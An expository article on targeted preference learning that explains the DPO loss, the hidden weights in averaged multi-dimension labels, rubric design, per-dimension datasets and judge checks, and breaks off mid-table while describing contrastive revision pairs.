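# Targeted Preference Learning: Training Language Models on Chosen Preference Dimensions

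## Preference training and the single score it usually learns from

Targeted preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on chosen qualities of their answers, such as truthfulness or brevity. Ordinary preference training uses a single overall verdict, in which a person or a second language model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Collecting these verdicts often costs less than paying experts to write answers. This training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after developers have fine-tuned it on example answers.

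A preference dimension is one quality on which responses can differ. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. An overall label marks which response is preferred without identifying the dimensions that decided it. Standard training methods learn from pairs with only this label.

### From pairs to a reward

To learn from pairs, developers need some account of how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

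$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model in two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before replacing them. Developers first train a separate reward model, a network that outputs a single number per response, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become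 more likely. Left alone, this process pushes the model into text on which the reward model is unreliable, or onto a handful of high-scoring answers. So the objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from that copy, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that movement.

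### The DPO loss

RLHF needs several networks and constant sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues gave a short derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same optimum by training directly on the preference pairs.

Suppose the model could be any probability distribution at all. Then the one that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

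It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

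The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the two language models. Now let π_θ be the model in training, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, and pick the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable. That gives the DPO loss:

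$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big(\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Here r̂(x, y) stands for β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), called the implicit reward of a response because DPO uses the trained model and its frozen copy together in place of a separate reward model. Writing the reward this way loses no generality if the reference model gives every response some probability, because any reward function then has an equivalent of this form that differs from it by a term that depends only on the prompt.

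In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO, the standard algorithm. *Tulu 3* (2024), a later open recipe for post-training language models, reports, however, that plain DPO slightly lowered an early checkpoint's average score, from 55.7 to 55.2, while a variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length reached 57.3.

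### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows what a pair contributes to training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

with r̂ for the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the final bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it sets how hard. It equals 1 − σ(m), where m, the logit, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get a factor above one half, and pairs that it already ranks correctly get less. (The paper's appendix prints the two responses the other way round inside this factor, which would put the most weight on pairs the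 model has already learned. The version in the main text is the right one.)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a factor of 0.5. Suppose that after some steps the log-ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 2.0. With β at 0.1, the paper's default, the logit is 0.2 and the factor is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45. The pair still has almost as much weight as on the first step, even though the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is now more than seven times what it is under the reference model. The difference would have to reach about 22 for the factor to fall to 0.1. With β at 0.5, the paper's setting for summarization, a difference of 2.0 gives a factor of 0.27. Values of β are not comparable across variants. *Tulu 3* sets β to 5 but divides by response length, so the effective multiplier for a 250-token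 response is 0.02.

The weighting depends only on how well the model already ranks the pair. It doesn't account for how much better the chosen response was or how sure the annotator felt. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that β, too, is normally fixed for all training examples, regardless of how decisive each verdict was.

### The missing reason

The loss also has no term for why an annotator chose a response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as logistic prediction of a binary label from a prompt and two responses. If one annotator picked a response for its accuracy and another picked a response for its tone, both choices enter the loss in the same way.

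A model can still learn a reason that recurs across many pairs, since training reinforces whatever regularly separates chosen from rejected responses, including features nobody wanted it to learn. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) divides features into those a developer wants the model to prefer, such as correctness and safety, and those it should be indifferent to, such as length, formatting and style markers. The paper considers data clean when no feature in the second group helps predict the label.

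That condition is hard to meet, as a small result in the DPO paper suggests. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it preferred DPO's to PPO's in 47% of comparisons. When the question also mentioned concision, the figure was 54%, closer to the 58% from human raters. With the simpler question, GPT-4 had tended to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries. Training on overall labels gathered that way would have taught a model some of this preference for length, with no sign of it in the labels.

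The gap comes more from the labels than from the loss function. The ordinary loss can teach a single dimension if the labels depend on that dimension alone. In another of the paper's experiments, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of movie-review continuations, so the labels depended only on sentiment, and DPO learned positive sentiment more efficiently than PPO did.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a single score is defensible for tasks whose objectives can be measured on a common scale, stay stable across contexts, and can legitimately be traded off against each other. Code that must pass a set of tests comes close to meeting these conditions. A reassuring but false answer does not, because comfort should not compensate for falsehood. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it makes clear that using an overall label assumes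 these conditions hold.

### What averaging hides

Some datasets record separate dimensions, but developers then average them into a single score at the last step. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. *Tulu 3* uses the same four ratings. It gathers four responses to each prompt, averages each response's ratings, marks the response with the highest mean as chosen, and picks the rejected one at random from those with a lower mean. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) still used this recipe as its state-of-the-art starting point.

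Consider two responses under that rule. The scores are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.

| | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Response B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| A minus B | +1 | +1 | −3 | +2 | +0.25 |

In UltraFeedback, truthfulness means agreement with the facts, and honesty means admitting uncertainty. A might therefore be a thorough, candidly hedged answer that gets the facts wrong, and B a correct answer that is overconfident. A has the higher mean, so it becomes the chosen response. DPO then raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, which trains the model in the wrong direction on truthfulness, the dimension where the two responses differ most.

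The bottom row shows the dimension gaps, which are the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score on each dimension. The gaps differ in sign, so this is a conflicting pair. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) keeps information about such conflicts by labeling the same comparison separately for each objective. Here those labels would be A, A, B and A. The averaged label omits both the disagreement between dimensions and the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.25 has the same effect on the loss as a lead of 3.

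If truthful responses win most of their comparisons across a dataset, training on averaged labels will raise truthfulness on balance, and there is some evidence that it does. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with standard DPO as one of their baselines. With DPO, all four models improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by between 1 and 13 points. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys precise instructions, three models lost about half a point and the fourth gained five. The TruthfulQA gains should count for less because UltraFeedback drew some of its prompts from that test (Tulu 3 trained on a version without them). Still, the averaged signal does not necessarily harm truthfulness, but its effects vary across dimensions and the developer does not choose them.

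### Weights and trade-offs

Averaging scores implicitly assigns a weight to each dimension. A weight vector makes these weights explicit, with one number per dimension, adding up to 1. The plain mean of four scores corresponds to the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to several objectives by training toward a weighted sum of the dimensions' rewards.

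In the example above, a fairly small change to that vector reverses the label. If truthfulness gets more weight and the other three split the remainder equally, the label changes from A to B once the weight on truthfulness passes 4/13, or about 0.31. A developer who considers truthfulness slightly more important than the rest would therefore train on the opposite label.

No weight vector is correct for everyone, so researchers often train several models with different weights and compare them. The standard basis for comparison is the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three models score (70, 60), (60, 70) and (58, 65) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is not on the front, because the second scores higher on both dimensions. The choice between the first two depends on how much one values helpfulness relative to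 harmlessness.

### Three baselines called uniform

Claims for targeted training usually take the form of a gain over uniform training, and the word "uniform" covers three different set-ups.

It can mean training on overall labels. Each pair has one verdict, and whatever weights the annotator or judge applied stay unknown.

It can mean equal weights on all dimensions. The developer then has a separate score for each dimension and can combine them evenly in more than one way. Averaging the scores first, as in the example, gives one label favouring A and a loss that keeps pushing the model toward A. Averaging four DPO losses, one per dimension, gives three that favour A and one that favours B, and these balance when the implicit rewards give A a 75% chance of winning. The first method therefore teaches a stronger preference for A than the second, even though both weight the dimensions equally.

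Or it can mean unselected pairs, where the developer trains on the whole pool instead of choosing pairs by their gap on some dimension. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) made this comparison on reasoning tasks. It ranked pairs by how far the two responses differed on a given quality of reasoning, and found that DPO on the top 5,000 pairs did as well as DPO on all 16,500, and sometimes better.

A gain over one of these baselines does not imply a gain over the others. Cui and colleagues found a small difference between two of them without any targeting. They trained one reward model on the evenly averaged ratings and another on GPT-4's single overall ratings, keeping the other training data and the settings the same. Across four sets of human preferences, the averaged version agreed with people 71.0% of the time and the overall version 69.9%, with most of the difference coming from a single dataset.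 The rating procedure may explain part of this difference, since GPT-4 saw all four responses side by side when it rated separate dimensions but only one at a time when it gave overall ratings. If a targeted method used the detailed ratings and beat a baseline trained on overall labels by one point, better annotation might therefore account for the entire gain.

Training on selected pairs may beat training on an unselected pool because pairs with large score gaps have cleaner labels, whichever dimension is used to select them. A fair test would include pairs selected on another dimension and a random sample of the same size. The baseline that gives equal weight to the same scores, on the same pairs, comes closest to isolating the effect of which dimension is chosen.

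### Where targeting can enter

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Liu, Fang and colleagues sort variants of DPO by the component of the loss that each one changes, and targeted methods can be sorted in a similar way. Developers can write or select pairs in which the chosen response is better on the dimension they care about. They can change the loss so that each pair's weight depends on its dimension gaps. They can restrict the training signal to parts of a response, such as the sentence that contains a false claim. In reinforcement learning, they can keep a separate reward for each dimension and weight the rewards before adding them up.

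## Choosing a dimension and labelling it

Each of these methods needs labels that show which response is better on the chosen dimension. The instruction "Be more truthful" is too vague to produce consistent labels. Given the same pair, one annotator might mark down a response for a false date, while another marks down a correct response for sounding overconfident.

### Writing a rubric

A developer turns the wish into a dimension by writing a rubric, which describes what counts toward the score, what doesn't, and how each score differs from the next. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written standard for every score from 1 to 5 on each dimension and required a rationale with each score. Their definition of truthfulness covers consistency with the prompt, with real-world knowledge and within the response itself. A scale along those lines might look like this (the wording is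 only an illustration):

| Score | Truthfulness |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every checkable claim is correct and no claim contradicts another |
| 4 | A minor detail is wrong, but the error would not mislead a reader on anything important |
| 3 | The main answer is right, but a supporting claim is wrong |
| 2 | The main answer is wrong, though some supporting claims are right |
| 1 | Most claims are false |

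The rubric also needs to list what annotators should ignore, which here would be length, tone and missing information. "I don't know" therefore earns a 5. That score is correct on this dimension, but it means a model could become more truthful by claiming less. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) guard against this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by counting only TruthfulQA answers that are both truthful and informative.

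Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SPEECHCRITIC*, wrote exclusions into a rubric for speech. Listeners compared two recordings of the same Japanese or Spanish line against an English original, on speaker identity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts. The rubric excluded problems with emotion, timing and pronunciation from the artifacts dimension so that they would not be counted twice. For emotion, listeners judged how well each recording matched the original, so that the more dramatic reading would not win by default. Listeners could call a tie on any dimension but had to pick an overall winner.

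The first draft of a rubric will not cover every case. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had to decide whether coherence ratings should consider earlier turns, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. They measured agreement between annotators with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As they improved the process, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness and from 0.169 to 0.387 for coherence. Clearer guidelines explain only part of the rise, because the team also kept the three annotators who agreed most out of up to five and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, which raises agreement almost by construction. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points,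 which raised kappa to 0.791 for helpfulness but only from 0.416 to 0.427 for complexity.

This kind of filtering treats disagreement as error. In arguing that objectives depend on context, Zhou and colleagues point out that words like "helpful" and "fair" have no fixed boundaries across domains, so annotators may disagree because of expertise, culture or professional norms. *HelpSteer* (2023) warns that all its annotators were in the United States and that people elsewhere may have a different idea of a helpful answer. Its successor, HelpSteer2, also used only US-based annotators. A developer who deletes disputed pairs without reading them may lose the ones that show where the rubric is ambiguous.

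### Same responses, or different prompts for each dimension

A practical reason to ask about dimensions separately is that models make labelling errors when they have to weigh several aspects at once, an observation that *RMBOOST* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work as its starting point. Public datasets separate dimensions in two quite different ways.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 have scores for each response on every dimension. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead has comparisons of the same pairs of responses on two dimensions. Annotators chose the more helpful response in each pair and, in a separate judgment, the more harmful one, so a response can win on helpfulness and lose on safety. Each response also has a label for whether it is harmful at all, which matters because the less harmful of two responses may still be dangerous.

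For its HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, the AI company Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers sought help and picked the more helpful response at each step. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, confirms the separate collection.

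| Dataset | Size | What the labels record | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four responses each | Scores of 1–5 for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | Scores of 0–4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | At least three people per response |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs | More helpful and more harmful response in each pair; 19 harm categories, three levels of severity | People working with AI |
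| HH-RLHF | About 160,000 comparisons | More helpful or more harmful response, depending on the conversation | Crowdworkers |

Reported dataset sizes differ between papers. Ji and colleagues count 166,800 preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, including a set in which a single verdict weighs helpfulness and harmlessness together. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports 83,400 entries, exactly half as many. The round figure for HH-RLHF comes from *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), while Ivison and colleagues trained on 158,530 comparisons.

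The difference in design limits how a developer can use the data, because selecting pairs by dimension gap requires labels for the same responses on each dimension. In HH-RLHF, a red-team pair has no helpfulness label, so the labels don't show whether the safer response was also less helpful. The prompt also indicates which dimension was labelled. A model trained on both halves, together or in sequence, can therefore learn to be helpful when a question looks ordinary and careful when it looks provocative, without any labelled examples of how to trade one against the other. The helpfulness conversations also improve as they go on, while the red-team ones get worse. This difference may cause subtle problems in RLHF, according to the 2022 paper.

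The split does make HH-RLHF convenient for experiments that need one objective at a time. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses it to train 54 small reward models on single objectives and on the mixture. Researchers can also add a dimension after the data has been labelled. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* pairs HH-RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, although the crowdworkers never rated humour.

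### Checking that the dimensions are separate

Two columns of scores with different names may still measure the same thing. The usual check is the correlation between them, and Wang and colleagues published each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both versions of their dataset:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
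| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so training on correctness would be nearly the same as training on helpfulness. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, which makes it a much better candidate for separate control.

A low correlation can mislead, though, because random error in the ratings pulls correlations toward zero, and annotators agreed on coherence far less than on helpfulness. Coherence scores also have little room to vary. Their mean in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, since the newer models that wrote the responses rarely produced incoherent text. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason that coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness.

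These are correlations between the scores of individual responses. Preference training uses the differences between the two responses in a pair, so the correlation between the differences in each dimension is more relevant. Hard prompts can lower both truthfulness and helpfulness for every response, which makes the scores correlate even if the more truthful response in a pair is often the less helpful one.

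The share of conflicting pairs measures that disagreement directly, as long as the developer counts ties separately. There is a rule of thumb for what to expect. If the gaps on two dimensions follow a bivariate normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ, then

$$\text{share of conflicting pairs} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 33%, and 0.943 gives about 11%. Real scores are whole numbers or averages of a few, with many ties, so the observed share will usually be lower. By the formula, if the correlation between gaps is 0.943, only about 1,100 of 10,000 pairs would contain any information about which dimension should take priority when the two conflict.

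Finer categories don't necessarily solve this. Among the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, and insults overlap noticeably with discrimination. Most other pairs have low or negative correlations. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between dividing harm more finely and keeping the categories independent.

### Checking the judge on each dimension

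A judge model can agree with people about which response is better and still score individual dimensions poorly. The published checks on UltraFeedback cover only overall comparisons, so they don't test the truthfulness or honesty score on its own. On 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time, where random answers would give 33%. The annotators agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the resulting verdicts were closer to the annotators' than to GPT-4's.

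In SpeechCritic, Huo and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, to label comparisons both with only the recordings, transcripts and rubric, and with added hints from acoustic measurements, such as differences in duration. The hints were calibrated on about 300 comparisons labelled by people. They raised the model's agreement with listeners on individual dimensions from 42.3 to 48.5 in macro-F1, which gives equal importance to A, B and tie verdicts. A single listener scores about 79 against the panel. Overall accuracy went from 71.3% to 69.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so checking only the overall verdicts would have missed the improvement.

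Much of the problem was that Gemini produced too few ties. Without hints, it labelled 19.8% of dimension-level judgments a tie, while the listeners' majority verdict was a tie in 55.1%. For pronunciation, the figures were 21% and 70%. Labels like these would create dimension gaps where people hear no difference, and a developer could then train on those false gaps.

When a judge is forced to choose, its opinion on another dimension may influence its preference. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It could also explain some of the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, where the same people rated both. Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that factual accuracy matters more once nearly every response is coherent. The correlation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

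An edit test can show whether a judge scores each dimension independently. The developer changes one date in each of a few hundred responses so that it is false, then has the judge score tone and clarity again. Neither score should change, so any average drop estimates how much truthfulness affects the judge's scores for tone and clarity. The reverse test, in which the developer makes a response ruder without altering its claims, shows whether tone affects the truthfulness score. Scoring each dimension in a separate call prevents the judge's earlier scores from influencing later ones, but its general impression of the response can still influence them all.

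### Do detailed labels make better training data?

Early evidence slightly favours detailed labels. In UltraFeedback's reward-model test, the model trained on averaged scores led the one trained on overall scores by one point across four test sets. Most of that lead came from WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions, where accuracy was 65.2% against 62.0%. The gap was one point or less on the other three sets. Cui and colleagues had mixed training data from those three sources into both models, so WebGPT was the only test from a source new to both, and probably the most informative.

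Ivison and colleagues took the comparison through to trained language models. They applied DPO to Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, using 14 preference datasets in turn, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. For UltraFeedback they tried both kinds of label on the same number of pairs:

| Training labels | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
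|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Overall score | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Averaged dimension scores | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on either kind of label gives most of the improvement over the starting model. Averaging adds around two points each on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, and loses a little on the other three. This comparison uses the same GPT-4 ratings as the original test, so the difference in rating procedure could again explain part of the gain. Both versions also produce a single label per pair, so the comparison tests the quality of that label rather than targeted training.

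The same paper finds that 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did as well as all of HH-RLHF, with averages of 58.0 and 58.1, and presents this as further support for labelling by dimension. Results from HelpSteer2 make that interpretation doubtful. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a reward model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks a known better response higher. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, 73.9% when trained on the plain comparisons in HH-RLHF, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. Both HelpSteer datasets label the same five attributes on the same scale, but the original's labels were of poorer quality, with only one annotator per response, and weaker models wrote its responses.

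Ji and colleagues report a larger benefit from separate labels. After they tuned Alpaca2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on single verdicts, it beat the untuned version in 88.6% of comparisons on harmlessness and 84.3% on helpfulness. With separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, those win rates rose to 94.0% and 87.4%. However, the researchers also changed the training algorithm, from ordinary RLHF for the single verdicts to a method for the separate labels that trains an additional model of harm and uses it as a constraint.

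These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the labels for the UltraFeedback tests came from a judge that newer models have since surpassed. SpeechCritic adds a more recent result, though for a speech judge and not a chat model. Rewarding the speech judge only for correct overall verdicts left its overall accuracy unchanged at about 69.5%. Rewarding it for correct verdicts on the separate dimensions raised overall accuracy to 71.2%, but macro-F1 on those dimensions fell from 52.4 to 45.7. Huo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward left out ties, which let the judge's tie predictions drift.

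### Choosing the prompts

A rubric can only register differences that the prompts bring out. Few responses to a request for a limerick differ in truthfulness. UltraFeedback draws on six sources of prompts, and Ivison and colleagues trained a separate model on the pairs from each:

| Prompt source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
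| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 58.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 | 58.6 |

Different prompt sources improve different abilities. Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, improved instruction following the most, and prompts from FLAN, a broad mix of language tasks, improved truthfulness the most. TruthfulQA was best in no category in the paper's reported scores, although the paper claims that every source is best in at least one. Training on TruthfulQA prompts left the model slightly below its starting score of 56.6 on truthfulness, which the researchers also measured with TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA set had 811 pairs, which may have been too few, since the largest set was more than 25 times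 as big. Still, training on prompts aimed at a dimension does not guarantee improvement on it.

The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered less. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middle or weakest group of models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

### Estimating the weights hidden in overall labels

When a dataset has both overall labels and dimension scores, a developer can estimate how much each dimension counted. Suppose that the reward in the Bradley-Terry model is a weighted sum of dimension scores. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

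$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{d} w_d\,\big(s_d(A) - s_d(B)\big)\Big)$$

where s_d is the score on dimension d, w_d is the weight to estimate, and b absorbs any habit of preferring whichever response comes first. This is ordinary logistic regression. The developer fits it on some prompts and measures its accuracy on others, and if the weights are all positive, dividing each by their total gives a weight vector. A weight near zero for truthfulness would mean that the overall labels contain little pressure toward truthfulness beyond what the other dimensions already supply.

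Correlated dimensions make the individual weights unreliable. In a linear regression with two predictors that correlate at 0.943, the variance of each estimated weight is about nine times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. Logistic regression has much the same problem. The model may predict choices well even though the split between the two weights changes from one sample to the next.

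Two datasets can also use the same name for a label but weight its components differently. If we treat helpfulness in the HelpSteer datasets as the overall label, correctness accounts for 73% of its variance in the first version and 89% in the second (the squares of the correlations above), while verbosity's share falls from 6.5% to 0.4%. A model trained on "helpfulness" from the first version would therefore learn something rather different from one trained on the second.

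SpeechCritic predicts listeners' overall choice from their votes on five dimensions. For each dimension of a comparison, Huo and colleagues subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A and divided by the number of listeners. If two of three listeners preferred A's timing and the third called it a tie, timing scored +2/3. They added the five scores with equal weights and fitted a logistic curve from that sum to the majority's overall choice. On 302 English–Japanese comparisons, each tested on a model fitted without it, the sum predicted 93.0% of overall choices. A more flexible model, with separate weights for each dimension and extra terms for ties, predicted 92.1%, so there was no reason to prefer unequal weights. On 293 English–Spanish comparisons, where listeners agreed less, the equal-weight sum predicted 82.6%.

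Huo and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the five dimensions are exhaustive, or that their equal-weight sum caused the overall choice. One reason for caution is that listeners picked an overall winner before judging the dimensions, so some may have adjusted their dimension judgments to match that choice. Collecting the overall choices and the dimension scores from different groups of people would remove that problem.

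The method is harder to apply to text, because a listener can hear a clipped word but a reader has to look up a date to know that it is wrong. If annotators instead score truthfulness by how convincing an answer sounds, the regression will estimate how much they value sounding true rather than being true.

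## Writing preference pairs that differ on one dimension

A preference pair can differ on many dimensions even if its label reliably reflects only one. If a model answers the same question twice, one answer may contain a false claim, and the two may also differ in their openings, examples and length. An annotator who judges only truthfulness will choose the accurate answer, but DPO then raises the probability of that whole answer, including its opening, examples and length.

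### Why DPO learns whatever goes with the label

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss without assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that each pair contains an independent draw from both. Response a then appears as chosen over response b with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and b appears as chosen over a with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). DPO is logistic prediction, so its best possible logit for this pair is the log of the ratio between those two probabilities:

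$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

The implicit reward of a response is therefore log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant, and the optimal model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Any feature more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones raises this ratio, whether or not it affected the label.

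Length is the standard example, because a correct explanation often needs more words than a wrong one. Suppose annotators label only truthfulness, and 60% of the chosen responses are long, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. Long responses are then 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and short responses are 0.67 times as common. If nothing else separates the two groups, the optimum multiplies the odds of a long response by 2.25^(1/β). With β at 1, a model that started at even odds would write long responses 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 3,300, and short responses practically disappear. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves in the same direction.

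If chosen and rejected responses are equally likely to be long, the ratio is 1 and length has no effect. Developers can get closer to this by discarding pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, but that also discards cases in which the truth takes longer to explain. Some penalise length in the loss instead. Developers can also write the responses in each pair to be similar in length.

### Revising a response instead of sampling another

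D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, introduced a method of this kind called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the paper in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The model in training answers a prompt. This answer becomes the rejected response.
2. A stronger model receives the prompt and the answer, with instructions to act as a teacher who improves a student's work as little as possible. It reasons about what to fix, copies everything that needs no correction, and doesn't mention that the result is a revision.
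3. The revision becomes the chosen response.
4. The developer discards revisions that break the required format or change the length too much, then trains on the remaining pairs.

Copying text from one response into the other helps because the two responses' log-probability terms have opposite signs in the gradient of the DPO loss, and each is a sum over tokens. If the responses share an identical opening, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly. After the first edit, the terms for shared words cancel only partly because the text before them differs. Still, much more of the training signal falls on the edits than it would with two unrelated answers.

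To measure the effect, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4-turbo was the stronger model. The researchers compared the two responses in each pair by Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct tokens that both responses contain, and by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

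| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Jaccard (%) | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
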